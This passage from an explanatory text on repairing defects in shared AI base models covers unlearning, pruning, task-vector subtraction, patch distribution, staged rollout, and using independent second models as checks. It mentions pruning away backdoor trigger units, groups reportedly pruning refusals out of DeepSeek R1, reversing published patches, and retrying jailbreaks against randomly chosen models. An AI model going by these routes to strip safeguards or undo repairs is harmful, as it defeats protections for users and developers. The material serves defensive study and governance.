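$$\|h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2,$$

where $h$ gives the model's features for a text, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants.

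The unlearning method RMU is very effective until someone trains the model further. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text and found that the model treated with RMU needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as the one trained with medical tokens removed. The RMU model started out worse at medicine than the filtered model but improved steeply almost at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests this may be because unlearning suppresses a behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

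A developer can also prune a model by setting some of its weights to zero. To remove a backdoor, the developer can prune hidden units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, since they may exist only to detect the trigger. Pruning takes little compute or data. But it fails if the backdoor uses the same units as normal behaviour, because removing those units would also damage the model. Some groups have reportedly removed political refusals from DeepSeek's R1 in a similar way, so pruning can work on other defects too.

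### Subtracting a defect

Another method starts by making the defect worse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic comments. They recorded how its weights had changed and then moved the original weights in the opposite direction. If $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ the set after the toxic training, then

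$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far to move, and the developer chooses it by testing several values. The table compares this method with others. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
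| After training on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| After subtracting the change | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| After training on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| After training to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over $10^{10}$ |

The last method removed the toxicity by destroying the model. Subtraction did best overall, but each percentage comes from a thousand outputs, and 8 toxic outputs versus 18 is about the smallest difference that chance would be unlikely to produce.

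Subtracting the weight changes caused by toxic training is less reliable on a newer model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* reports that, in 2025 experiments with Llama 2, plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity much without harming other abilities. The toxic training had also changed weights in ways that training on almost anything would. Excluding from the subtraction the part that the toxic change had in common with seven unrelated changes, such as one from training on physics books, solved most of the problem.

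Subtraction is attractive for inherited defects because $\tau$ is only a list of numbers. A base model's developer could compute it once and publish it as a patch for everyone who had already fine-tuned the model. Suppose a descendant has weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the result of its own fine-tuning. The patch changes its outputs by approximately

$$f(\theta_0 + \delta - \lambda\tau) - f(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx -\lambda J\tau,$$

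where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0 + \delta$. If these derivatives are nearly the same as at $\theta_0$, the patch does to the descendant what it did to the base. If fine-tuning has changed them a great deal, the patch could do anything.

There is some evidence that weight changes can carry over to descendants. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models fine-tuned from one base often stay close enough that mixing their weights works well. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face and tried adding each one's weight change to their own fine-tuned models. The best choices raised the average score on four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. Because these were the best of 427 candidates, the result shows only that some changes are compatible.

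Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, came closer to testing a patch. They took models that had become less safe during fine-tuning and added a weight change meant to restore their safety training. Simply adding the change cut the share of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0% in a programming model and from 47.1% to 4.2% in a mathematics model, but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% in a medical model. Their own method, which adjusts the change to interfere less with each model's task, reduced the medical model's share to 0.2%.

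A repair computed elsewhere can therefore work on an already fine-tuned model, but it can also make that model worse, so the owner has to test the result. These experiments restored a good property that fine-tuning had weakened. None of them computed a defect's weight change on a base model and subtracted it from a range of descendants that had inherited the defect, which is the test an owner would most like to see.

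A patch is also specific to its base model. Separately trained models arrange their hidden units differently, and *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) confirms that simply adding one model's task vector to another fails when the two were pretrained differently, although aligning the models first helps considerably. An owner who moves to a newly pretrained base will probably need a new patch.

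### Getting repairs to the products

A provider that hosts a model can repair it for every customer at once, but it can spread a mistake just as quickly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update of April 2025. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, which protects them from bad updates but leaves them with every defect already in that version. Customers who test each new version before switching get some of the repairs and avoid some of the bad updates, but they have to repeat the tests every time.

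Staged release limits the damage from a bad update by giving it to a small share of users first. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the existing flaw causes. Suppose the flaw causes 100 failures a day, and there is a 5% chance that the repair introduces a new fault causing 10,000 a day, which the provider would notice and reverse after one day. Releasing the repair to everyone immediately would cause 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 failures on average. Giving it to 1% of users for the first day would result in 99 failures among those still waiting and an average of 5 among those who have it. That total of 104 makes staging the better choice. If the old flaw caused 1,000 failures a day, staging would result in 995, compared with 500 for immediate release, so it would be better to release the repair at once.

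This assumes that a day with 1% of users is enough to reveal the fault. It wouldn't be if the fault had a rare trigger, or if users liked it, as they did in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic model.

Rollback, which restores the previous version, is the fastest remedy once a provider notices a bad update. It also restores any defects the update had fixed, and it can't undo what happened in the meantime. If the faulty model wrote insecure code, that code is still running. If another developer trained a student model on the faulty model's answers, the student needs a separate repair.

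A developer that has released a model's weights can replace the file on Hugging Face so that later downloads include the repair, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have. Each owner of a copy must hear about the defect, recognise that it affects their product, and apply the repair. Owners who fine-tuned the model may have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base, which they can do only if they kept the training data. Owners who trained a low-rank adapter and stored it separately have an easier task, because they can load the adapter onto the repaired base and test whether it still works.

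Notification is therefore the only one of these measures that can reach someone with a downloaded copy, but it is also the weakest, because that person has to act on it. A published patch may even help attackers, since anyone who has $\lambda\tau$ can add it back to undo the patch, and comparing the old and new weights may show where the weakness was.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes stopping a harm from correcting its cause. A bank can switch off a faulty chatbot within minutes, but the repair may have to come from the base model's developer, a company the bank has never dealt with. The bank could also move to another base model, but this is expensive because applications come to depend on a particular model's quirks.

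### A second model as a check

A company that can't be sure of finding or repairing every defect can try to limit the damage by using more than one base model. In the simplest arrangement, a second model does the same work, and any case where their outputs differ goes to a person.

Suppose two models each get 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, so the first makes 500 errors. If the second model's errors are independent, it also gets 5% of those 500 cases wrong, so it misses 25 errors and catches 475. If it instead repeats half of the first model's errors, it misses 250. Ten times as many errors get through, although the second model is just as accurate.

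The company would have trouble noticing the difference, because the related model looks more convenient. The related model disagrees with the first model in 500 cases, half of them false alarms. The independent model disagrees in 950 cases, so staff would have almost twice as many to review.

Real models share errors, even when they come from different companies, so the second figure is probably more realistic than the first. Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose a better partner, since their compression measure can be computed from ordinary text that the models write. But they found only a modest association between the measure and shared errors, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. They also point out that differences between systems come partly from their instructions, memory and tools. If both models read the same mistaken document,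 having different bases may not help.

Another arrangement is to pick one of several models at random for each request. With the two models that share half their errors, 2.5% of people fail with both, and another 5% fail with only one. If the company used a single model, 5% of people would fail however often they tried. With random choice, the people who fail with both models still fail every time, but only an eighth of those who fail with one model fail three times in a row. The share who fail on all three attempts falls from 5% to about 3.1%. The average failure rate per attempt is still 5%, so random choice spreads the same number of failures over more people.

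Choosing a model at random for each request is a weak defence against attackers who can retry. If a jailbreak works on one of three models, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 87% chance of reaching that model at least once, so the service is little safer than its weakest model. The service can also give different answers to the same question, which may be hard to explain to someone whose loan application depended on which model was chosen.

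### Training models to fail separately

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They prove theorems but report no experiments.

Training a model involves random choices, such as its initial weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Some errors come from an unlucky seed, and training again with a new one may fix them. Others come from an unlucky dataset, and every model trained on that dataset will tend to make them.

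A group that is missing from the data is the clearest case of the second kind. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to some small group, and the developer has a random sample of $N$ qualified applicants. The chance that the sample includes nobody from the group is

$$(1 - 0.001)^N,$$

which is 37% for 1,000 applicants, 5% for 3,000 and 0.7% for 5,000. If the group is missing, a hundred models trained on the sample may all reject its members. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method of training can avoid this in general. To bring the chance of joint failure down to $\gamma$, a developer may need about $\log(1/\gamma)$ times as much data as one accurate model requires.

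With enough data, the developer can train each model on a separate share. If a model trained on such a share misjudges a certain applicant with probability $q$, then $t$ models trained this way all misjudge her with probability $q^t$. However, each model will usually be less accurate than one trained on all the data.

Cohen and colleagues also show when new seeds are enough. They need a training method whose decision about a given person depends mostly on the seed and hardly on which sample it received. If the decision for the same seed differs between two samples with probability at most $\rho$, and $q$ is below one half, then for at least a share $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$ of samples, the chance that $k$ models all fail the person is at most

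$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k.$$

With $q = 5\%$, $\rho = 1\%$ and three models, this is 0.8% for at least nine samples in ten. Such methods exist for many problems, but they need so much data that Cohen and colleagues recommend separate shares unless the developer wants this kind of stability for another reason.

Neither technique removes a blind spot in a shared base model. Suppose a tenth of all possible base models have features that make every classifier built on them fail a certain applicant, while classifiers built on the rest never fail her. Three classifiers built on one base then have a 10% chance of all failing her, compared with 0.1% for three built on separate bases. Fresh seeds and fresh task data don't change the 10%, because the fault is in the shared base. Cohen and colleagues conclude that repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally repair such a blind spot. Full fine-tuning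 on the right data might, as it did with the yellow squares, but the improvement would come from the data rather than the number of models.

### The case for one well-tested base

Using several base models means giving some of the work to weaker ones, which raises the overall failure rate even when the models' errors are independent. If the best model fails on 5% of cases and the second-best on 8%, dividing the work equally between them gives a failure rate of 6.5%. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, the newest models' greater accuracy outweighed their shared errors.

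Using more suppliers also gives attackers more targets. If each supplier has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes its customers' data, a company that sends the same data to three of them has a 5.9% chance per year of at least one such breach.

The strongest reason to concentrate on one base is that testing is expensive. Suppose each base has a different flaw that appears on one input in 10,000, and the industry can afford 30,000 tests. If everyone uses the same base and it gets all the tests, the chance of missing its flaw is 5%. If users are divided equally among three bases and each gets 10,000 tests, the chance of missing each flaw is 37%. On average, 37% of users are then left with an undiscovered flaw, compared with 5% for the single base.

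Using three bases instead of one does not reduce the risk that everyone has an undiscovered flaw, because the chance that all three flaws escape is $0.37^3$, the same 5% as with a single base. On average, the single base is much better. Its advantage may be even greater in practice, since a large community of users would also report flaws that the tests had missed.

The argument depends on tests being able to find the flaw. A backdoor with a secret trigger could escape 30,000 tests as easily as 10,000. If each base has a 5% chance of containing such a backdoor, there is a 5% chance that a single shared base exposes everyone. With three independent bases, the chance that everyone is exposed falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that someone is exposed rises to 14%. The average share of users exposed is 5% either way, so the choice depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of systems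 affected. The choice hardly matters for a chatbot that recommends films, but three bases would be much safer for the software that controls power stations, provided that the grid could survive the loss of a third of the stations.

A company can also put most of its effort into one base and keep a second one only for checking. The checker doesn't have to be as good as the main model. In the earlier example, a checker that is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the main model's, would catch 400 of the 500 errors. The more accurate checker, which repeats half of the main model's errors, would catch 250. The less accurate checker would also raise 1,900 false alarms instead of 250, so the company would have to weigh the harm from missed errors against the staff time spent reviewing false alarms.
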